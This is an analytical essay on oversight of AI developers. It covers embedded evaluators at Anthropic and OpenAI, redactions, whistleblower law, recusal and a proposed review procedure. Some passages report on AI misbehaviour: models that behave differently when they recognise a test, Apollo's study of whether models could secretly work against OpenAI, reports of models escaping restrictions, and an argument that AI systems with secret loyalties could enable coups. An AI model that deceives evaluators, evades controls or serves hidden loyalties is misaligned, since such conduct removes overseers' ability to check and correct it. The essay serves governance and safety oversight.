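Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests shortly before release can come too late. A model can cause serious harm while the company is still using it privately, and the Hugging Face breach happened well before any final test. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

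An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), said they can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors.

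On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares four of the arrangements, using the terms that *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from OpenAI and Apollo.

| | What they can see | What they examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
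| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Its conclusions, after redactions that Anthropic can require |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports, after redactions of confidential information |
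| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model and records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Problems in training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | What it learns as the work progresses |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors see only what they need for an agreed task. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but it may never see worrying evidence from a different run.

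A narrow task has some advantages. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and they could spend all of that time reading the company's records without settling anything. They are more likely to reach a clear answer if they have specific claims to test, such as whether training rewarded a model for subverting its developers. A good compromise would be to let the company and the assessor agree on the main task, but let the assessor demand records on anything else that looks dangerous.

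### What METR found and what Anthropic redacted

In its largest published assessment at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Much of this work came before Anthropic announced the wider access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

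METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate matters because a doubling is part of the test for when Anthropic's remaining firm commitments to delay can apply.

Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. METR also saw the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated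 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In this case, an embedded evaluator saw more than the summary that a company gives to outsiders. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out doubts that matter a great deal so close to a threshold. The omission is only weak evidence of self-interest, because companies often simplify for the public and Anthropic gave METR the document that revealed what was left out.

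The review appeared sixteen weeks after 15 July, too late to affect what Anthropic did with those models over the summer. Reviews can still change what the company tells people. In May, METR (2026) had found the same section of Anthropic's February report inadequately supported and said it expected a revised public version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge the report's main estimate. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers.

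That is a respectable reason, since helping competitors move faster could make everyone less safe. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it have to trust METR's choice among them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a particular problem because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An accountant can certify that a company followed an accepted standard, but no such standards exist yet for this question, and other researchers need the evidence to develop them.

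A company can keep information from competitors and still share it with its own overseers. Anthropic could let METR send its complete findings to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI could let its assessors send theirs to the Safety and Security Committee. The trustees and the committee could be required to keep trade secrets confidential. The evaluators could then tell these overseers about the three bad runs before a launch, even if the public learned of the runs only later or not at all.

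### How far the bank comparison holds

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has.

Gyges is right about legal authority. US law lets federal bank examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine the bank, or in serious cases remove its executives. METR has none of these powers. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could tell the public but could not force Anthropic to restore it.

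Even a government body may depend on a developer's cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. This would have been the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, who generally have to keep their findings secret. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Redactions matter so much because METR can only put pressure on Anthropic by telling other people what it found, while a bank examiner can act on evidence that nobody else will ever see.

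Legal powers don't guarantee that an examiner will be strict. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state examiners who took turns inspecting the same American banks on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. Their leniency seemed to come from greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. An AI evaluator might likewise go easy on a company for a public-spirited reason, such as a belief that its competitors are worse.

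The fixed schedule exposed this leniency. Developers could adopt a similar schedule by having METR and Apollo swap places every year. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the companies had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such ban presumably applies to individual people. It would still let evaluators rotate between companies.

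### Who chooses the evaluator

The best evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they check comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

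The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payments alone. METR already accepts no compensation for this work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and free tokens (the units of text that AI models process). At Anthropic, METR mostly used the tokens to analyse data. But Anthropic still chose METR, and nobody routinely repeats METR's work.

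METR has been fairly open about the pressures on its independence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had affected its process and its redaction choices. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, which removes a financial motive but not the influence of friendship or the wish to be invited back.

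Other evaluators may have less freedom than METR. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it approves reports by new evaluators. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers and looks to Mowshowitz like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

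A neutral body could assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that every developer paid into. It could also hire a second team to repeat part of each assessment, as in Gujarat. Repeat assessments would work best for tests that another team can rerun, such as the ten runs on biological weapons. Two experts can honestly disagree about how much AI has sped up research, so a repeat of METR's assessment would be harder to interpret than a second pollution reading.

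### OpenAI's exit agreements

Evaluators learn a good deal from employees, but Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A researcher who told Apollo about the three bad runs would therefore have to point Apollo to the records. Reuters reported that the companies had also considered having employees watch evaluators as they worked. This might protect trade secrets, but few people would criticise their manager with a colleague listening.

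For years, OpenAI put much stronger pressure on people who left to stay silent. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, though he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

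Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI powers to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

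Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had barred criticism of Anthropic. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

The clauses gave leaders control over what the best-informed critics could say, whether or not the leaders had asked for it. Neither case shows a leader drifting toward self-interest, because lawyers often add such clauses to standard contracts without much thought. Secrecy protected OpenAI's agreements until they were first reported. The company withdrew its version of the clause within about a week, which suggests that it could not easily defend the agreements in public.

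### What the law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. For example, a developer that launched a model after seven good runs and three bad ones might not break any law.

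California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

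Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least once a quarter, but a report that accuses one of them of wrongdoing doesn't go to that person. Quarterly reporting is valuable because it gives the board information that the chief executive can't filter, but it is slow. If a researcher reports the bad runs in the first week of a quarter and the model goes on sale in the second week, the directors could learn about them more than two months after the launch.

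SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer who saw test results while fixing a server might not, and a contractor who ran the test would not. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. Its original text covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It protects warnings about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law, and employees could not sign these rights away. A worker who lost their job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. These terms would make reporting safer for workers, but they would not give anyone the power to stop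 a launch.

Company policies determine who hears a concern first. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if the report was about that officer's conduct. But the officer also helps make the release decision, so a researcher who thought the chief executive was about to make a mistake would by default be reporting to one of the two people responsible for that decision. It would be safer to send every report about a release to a director elected by the trust.

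Going directly to the board can be risky without such a rule. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company gave him a warning after he shared a memo about weak security with some directors, and later dismissed him. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may have become more cautious after hearing his account.

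### What staff fear

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had struggled in internal tests to contain or control models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

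The report is second-hand, and "many" could mean thirty people or three thousand. Worried employees may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. The report is still important evidence, because these employees can see test results that the public cannot. It also fits the companies' own accounts of models that escaped their restrictions.

If the report is right, the employees have information but little power to act on it. They can tell a manager, who may already agree with them. They can report a specific danger under SB 53, but a general fear about the next model may not qualify. If they resigned, they would lose access to the evidence. Neither company lets its staff vote on whether to release a model, although Anthropic's employees can vote on one contested board seat.

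However, staff concern has had some effect. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that OpenAI is rethinking several safety strategies in response to fears from employees and others. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Employees therefore seem able to influence their leaders, at least when many are worried at once and the leaders are willing to listen.

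### Why people stay quiet

More people who know about a problem should mean a better chance that someone reports it. If n people know, and each has an independent chance p of speaking up, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows about a problem has a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 10% when ten people know and 87% when 200 do. Anthropic gives its unredacted Risk Reports to 200 or more employees, which should be enough to make a cover-up difficult.

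The weakness of this calculation is that colleagues do not decide independently. They own shares in the same company, have the same managers and often believe in the same mission, so whatever keeps one quiet may keep all 200 quiet. Each may also assume that someone else will report the problem, or that METR has already found it.

Equity gives employees an incentive to stay silent even without an exit agreement. Suppose an engineer at a developer holds $5 million in shares, and a public warning would lower the share price by 10%. By giving the warning, the engineer would lose $500,000 and risk losing their job, while most of the benefit would go to strangers. Confidential reports avoid much of this loss because they don't necessarily lower the share price. Companies could also promise in writing that nobody will lose vested equity for raising a safety concern in good faith.

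Loyalty can be harder to overcome, because it doesn't feel like pressure. Someone who joined a developer to make AI safer may sincerely believe that criticism would help a less careful competitor. Loyalty can also lead staff to defend a leader, as when nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman in 2023 before most had seen the evidence against him. The number of employees on one side is therefore poor evidence of who is right about a safety test, and one researcher with the results of all ten runs may be a better guide.

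That researcher could take the problem to an embedded evaluator, who would understand the results, could check them against the records and would own no shares in the company. For this to work, the researcher would need legal protection for speaking to the evaluator, and the company would have to give up the right to end the evaluator's access during an inquiry.

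## Two decisions worked through a combined procedure

A researcher or evaluator who finds the three bad runs must report them to someone with the power to act. The table compares four developers on the five questions, using the strongest standing check at each: the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the trust and its directors at Anthropic, and the board at Meta and SpaceX.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceX |
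|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the checker? | The foundation's board, which includes Altman | Trustees choose their successors and most directors | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Musk, through his votes |
| What does the checker see? | Whatever the company's directors receive | Risk Reports, and outside reviews on demand | Whatever directors request | Whatever directors request |
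| Does anyone ask the checker first? | For releases | Usually only after executives approve | No known requirement | Only for deals with insiders |
| What can the checker block? | Releases, and perhaps more | A launch, if four of seven directors agree | A launch, until he replaces the directors | A launch, until he replaces the directors |
| Who outside can enforce the check? | Two attorneys general | Holders of 10% of the voting shares for a year | Shareholders, in limited ways | Holders of 3% of the shares |

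OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release, while Anthropic's trustees are more separate from management.

### Six steps for a risky decision

A company could combine the safeguards that have worked best elsewhere into one procedure and use it whenever a decision could seriously harm outsiders and the leader making it stands to gain.

1. Write the criteria before anyone knows the result. They should cover what evidence stops a release, what has to change before work resumes and who can grant an exception. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 followed a threshold it had set more than a year earlier.
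2. Keep people who stand to gain out of the vote. They can give evidence and answer questions, but then they leave. In the Swiss experiments, many leaders broke a norm they had endorsed once the prize grew.
3. Record the reasons before the outcome is known. People who expect to explain how they decided tend to take less for themselves. Sharma adds that anyone who overrides a pause should be named, with their reasons, before the release, so that a chief executive can't "proceed first and explain later".
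4. Send dissent to the checker unedited. OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended on Altman for much of what they knew, and they turned to secret memos when they stopped trusting him.
5. Give the veto to someone the leader did not appoint. Newly elected Italian mayors often replaced the manager who ran their towns' auctions, and the auctions became less competitive as mayors stayed in office.
6. Have an outsider review every such decision later. In Indonesia, officials who knew that auditors would certainly come let less money go missing.

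Nobody has tested these steps together, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI. Research on recusal and dissent suggests that both can go wrong.

### Recusal and disclosure

Recusal means that people with a stake in a decision take no part in it. Some of the best evidence comes from the expert panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to a drug's maker voted in its favour about 63% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 52%. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. An AI evaluator who works with several developers may likewise be easier to trust than one who depends on a single company.

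But excluding biased members may change few decisions. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA panel meetings for a 2006 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. At 73% of the meetings, at least one participant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of panel members recused themselves. Leaving out the conflicted votes would often have made the result less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority. Members of a large panel can outvote a few biased colleagues, but nobody can outvote a chief executive who decides alone, so recusal should matter more at an AI developer.

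It is also harder to arrange there, because nearly everyone who understands the model owns shares. A rule that excluded every shareholder would leave the decision to people who know little about the model. A narrower rule could exclude anyone whose bonus, job or personal standing depends on this launch, along with their close relatives. At Anthropic, that would probably cover both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, according to Anthropic's prospectus. If every board seat were filled and both were excluded, a delay would need three of five votes instead of four of seven, and the trust would have elected four of the five voters.

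Disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, though companies often choose disclosure because it is easier. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, from 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Some advisers may have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate.

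Disclosure works better when people can still get rid of the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A developer should therefore ask executives about their interests months before a launch, when they can still give up a bonus tied to it. Training is a weaker substitute because it may remind directors of the mission but doesn't change their interests. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires directors who sit on both OpenAI boards to take annual training on their duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

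### Real and assigned dissent

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. The company's own researchers had raised the security concerns behind the delay, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Dissent can evidently reach decision-makers who are willing to listen, but a procedure also has to work when they aren't.

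One common method is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared this with ordinary consensus in a 1986 experiment on business decisions. Groups with built-in criticism made better recommendations, but consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to keep working together. A chief executive who values a harmonious team may therefore drop the method even though it works.

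Assigned criticism also tends to be weaker than sincere criticism. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed prompted a group to find more original solutions than someone playing the part. Role-played dissent can even help a group feel that it has dealt with the objections. A board should therefore look for the researcher who wants another month and read that person's memo with the raw results attached. If nobody objects, the board can appoint a devil's advocate, but unanimous agreement on an ambiguous test should also prompt the directors to ask whether anyone was afraid to speak.

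### Three checkers who think alike

Suppose, for illustration, that a bad choice has to get past three checkers, and each misses 30% of bad choices. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, all three miss a bad choice 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose that in one case in five they share the leader's view and all miss the problem together. In the other four cases they judge independently, as before. If c is the share of cases with a common blind spot, p is each checker's chance of a miss in the remaining cases, and n is the number of checkers, the chance that everyone misses is:

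c + (1 − c)·pⁿ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 22%

Part of the increase is because each checker now misses more often, in 44% of cases overall. But three independent checkers with that miss rate would all miss in only about 8.5% of cases, so most of the increase comes from the checkers tending to miss the same cases.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that everyone misses a bad choice |
|---|---|
| Three independent checkers | 2.7% |
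| Three who share the leader's view in one case in five | 22.2% |
| Four who share it in one case in five | 20.6% |
| Three, one of whom never shares it | 8.2% |

Adding a fourth like-minded checker barely reduces the risk, while replacing one of the three with an outsider cuts it by more than half. The outsider needs separate information as well as a separate employer, because a trustee, a director and an evaluator who all read the same summary may miss the same three runs. Nobody knows the real value of c at any developer. Shared wealth, long friendship and belief in the same mission could raise it, even among people of complete integrity.

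### A release before a revenue deadline

A hypothetical AI developer has a $400 million contract that depends on launching a new model before the quarter ends in nine days. The chief executive's bonus depends on that quarter's revenue. In three of ten test runs, the model gives a novice dangerous help toward making a biological weapon.

In January, the company wrote a rule for this. If three or more of the ten runs are bad, staff must do thirty more and count all forty. If eight or more of the forty are bad, the model stays off sale until two named safeguards are in place. Counting every run matters because chance can produce a good result. If the model's true rate of bad runs is 30%, a set of ten will show fewer than three bad runs about 38% of the time. A company that could run three sets and keep the best one would pass about 76% of the time.

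The chief executive, finance chief and head of sales explain what a delay would cost and then leave. Three directors whose pay does not depend on the quarter's results will decide. Before the new runs begin, the chief executive writes down a 2% chance that the model will contribute to serious harm within a year, and the head of testing writes down 10%. Each also states what result would change their mind. The researcher who ran the original test sends the directors all ten results and a one-page objection that no manager has edited.

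The extra runs take two weeks, so the company misses its deadline. Six of the thirty extra runs are bad, bringing the total to nine out of forty. The rule requires the safeguards, and the model goes on sale five weeks late. If the chief executive disagrees, they can ask the full board to reconsider, but the launch has to wait. Sharma proposes promptly reporting any attempt to bypass the safeguard to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct it, and imposing consequences for an unauthorised override.

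The developer can afford this only if it has prepared. It might write contracts that allow for safety delays, and keep enough cash to cover its computing bills during a delay. A large company can absorb some lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and it had raised enough to have $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Losing a $400 million contract would have cost it about 2% of the quarter's revenue, though its huge commitments to suppliers make it less able to absorb losses than these figures suggest.

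Six months later, an outside evaluator reviews the decision. No one has misused the model, and some directors think the company threw away $400 million. They are judging the decision by its outcome, which is a well-known error. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people judged the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly, even if they knew everything the decision-maker had known. The written record lets the evaluator judge the delay by the nine bad runs instead.

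Over many launches, the recorded estimates could also provide evidence about leader drift. Suppose the chief executive's estimates of risk start close to the testers' but fall further below them each year, especially when a launch would be profitable. The growing gap could also reflect market pressure, or testers who have become too cautious. But it would be much better evidence of drift than one disputed launch, and the board would have it before a disaster.

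OpenAI's committee could probably impose this delay now, and Anthropic's directors could vote for it if they learned of the results in time. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder would first have to give up some control, for example by signing a contract that gave an outside body a temporary veto. Investors have little leverage to demand this once they have bought their shares. *SpaceX’s investors are giving up control to buy into Musk’s vision* (Sulaeman, 2026) argued that regulators and investors should have insisted beforehand on governance worthy of the company's valuation.

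### An executive who wants the unrestricted model

The same chief executive later asks the head of security for three weeks of private access to a model still months from release. Staff would lift the restrictions on what the model will help with, and the company would keep no record of the sessions. The executive wants advice on a rival's takeover bid and on talks with a government, and says a leak would ruin both.

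Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that such models exist because developers make versions without the usual safeguards to test what a model can do. They also note that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. An executive with private access could therefore have an advantage over everyone outside the company for weeks or months.

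Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this could become dangerous in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025. Their argument mainly concerns the seizure of a state, including by the leaders of an AI company:

1. People who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate.
2. Those others can refuse. Soldiers can disobey, officials can stall, and employees can resign or warn the public.
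3. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of their work, and a leader could make the systems loyal to him or her alone.
4. The leader would then no longer need people who might refuse, so an old check on power would disappear without anyone abolishing it.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on, or that a small group could keep the most useful abilities to itself.

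In the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, staff used the threat of leaving to bring their chief executive back. Staff could make the same threat against a leader who had gone too far, but it would mean little at a company that could run without them. A model's restrictions preserve some of this check, because they block some requests that a conscientious employee would also refuse. Lifting those restrictions lets a leader get that work done without the possibility of refusal.

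The argument has gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone predicting catastrophe from concentrated power also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. A lone executive would still face courts, armed forces and rival companies, and AI would have to replace far more than a company's engineers to remove all of those obstacles. Spreading powerful models widely carries risks too. Three weeks of advice on a takeover bid is also far from a coup. The smaller worry is that the request would give one person an advantage that nobody could examine, and that the next request would involve a stronger model.

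The law gives the head of security little help. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's nearly identical RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but developers write these plans themselves. They must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The OpenAI framework written for SB 53 covers some internal models, but only for risks that come from circumventing oversight mechanisms, which an executive who has permission may not be doing.

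Under the procedure, the company has already listed the acceptable uses of an unrestricted model, such as safety testing. Advice on takeover bids isn't on the list, so the default answer is no. Neither the chief executive nor anyone the chief executive could dismiss, including the head of security, can approve the request. This step would be especially hard at SpaceX, because a request from Musk would be escalated to Musk himself, who is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, according to SpaceX's original prospectus.

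The request has to include the purpose, the dates and the reason the ordinary version of the model isn't enough. The executive can't give a good reason, since the restrictions don't prevent a model from analysing a takeover bid. The engineer who would have to lift the restrictions is allowed to write directly to the two outside approvers, and she tells them that the executive also asked for no records to be kept, which the executive's summary had left out.

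The approvers refuse, but offer five days with the restricted version, for the takeover bid only. The company will record the sessions, but only an outside reviewer bound to secrecy can read the records, which addresses the executive's legitimate worry about leaks. The system requires both approvers' consent before it opens access, so a frightened employee can't grant it under pressure.

An emergency may need a quicker answer. If attackers were inside the company's systems, the approvers could agree by telephone to let the defenders use an unrestricted model for 24 hours, and the reviewer would see the records the next day. The default should still be stricter for secret access than for a release, because customers lose something when a useful product is delayed, whereas the public loses almost nothing when an executive is denied secret access.

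Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies track who has access to internal models, how they vet those people and how often anyone breaks the rules. They suggest sending details about insider threats to regulators confidentially, because a public account could help a malicious employee. These reports should cover the chief executive too, since few insiders have more access or less supervision.

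### What the procedure costs

The number of people who can stop a launch affects how often the company delays harmless models. Suppose, again only for illustration, that three independent checkers each miss 30% of dangerous launches and wrongly object to 10% of harmless ones.

| Who can stop a launch | Dangerous launches that get through | Harmless launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one checker | 2.7% | 27.1% |
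| Any two of the three | 21.6% | 2.8% |

A sensible compromise would let any one checker impose a short delay, such as two weeks, but require two to extend it. The time limit would also restrain checkers who overreach. Even a short delay can harm people, for example if the delayed model could have found security flaws before criminals did. The checkers should have to consider that harm in writing, as they would any other reason.

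Adding checkers also adds people who could leak a company's secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for evaluators, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. These precautions are reasonable, but they can weaken the check they are meant to protect. OpenAI's evaluators already appear to have less access than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company could instead give one evaluator full access to the evidence on a disputed decision and strictly limit what that person can take away.

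Responsibility can also become so spread out that each checker relies on the others, as the Indonesian villagers seem to have relied on the auditors. A chief executive who recuses themselves can also use their absence as an excuse afterwards. To prevent this, one named person should sign for each part of the decision, and the chief executive should remain answerable for the accuracy of the evidence they supplied.

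Losing ground to competitors is the hardest drawback to control, because a rival that skips the steps may win the customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together and for governments to change the incentives. In its charter, OpenAI makes a more unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain has asked the company whether it still stands by this promise and how it would carry it out.

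Competition is a much weaker reason to reject the rule on private use. A developer loses no customers by refusing its chief executive an unrecorded session with an unrestricted model, so it could adopt that rule without waiting for its rivals.
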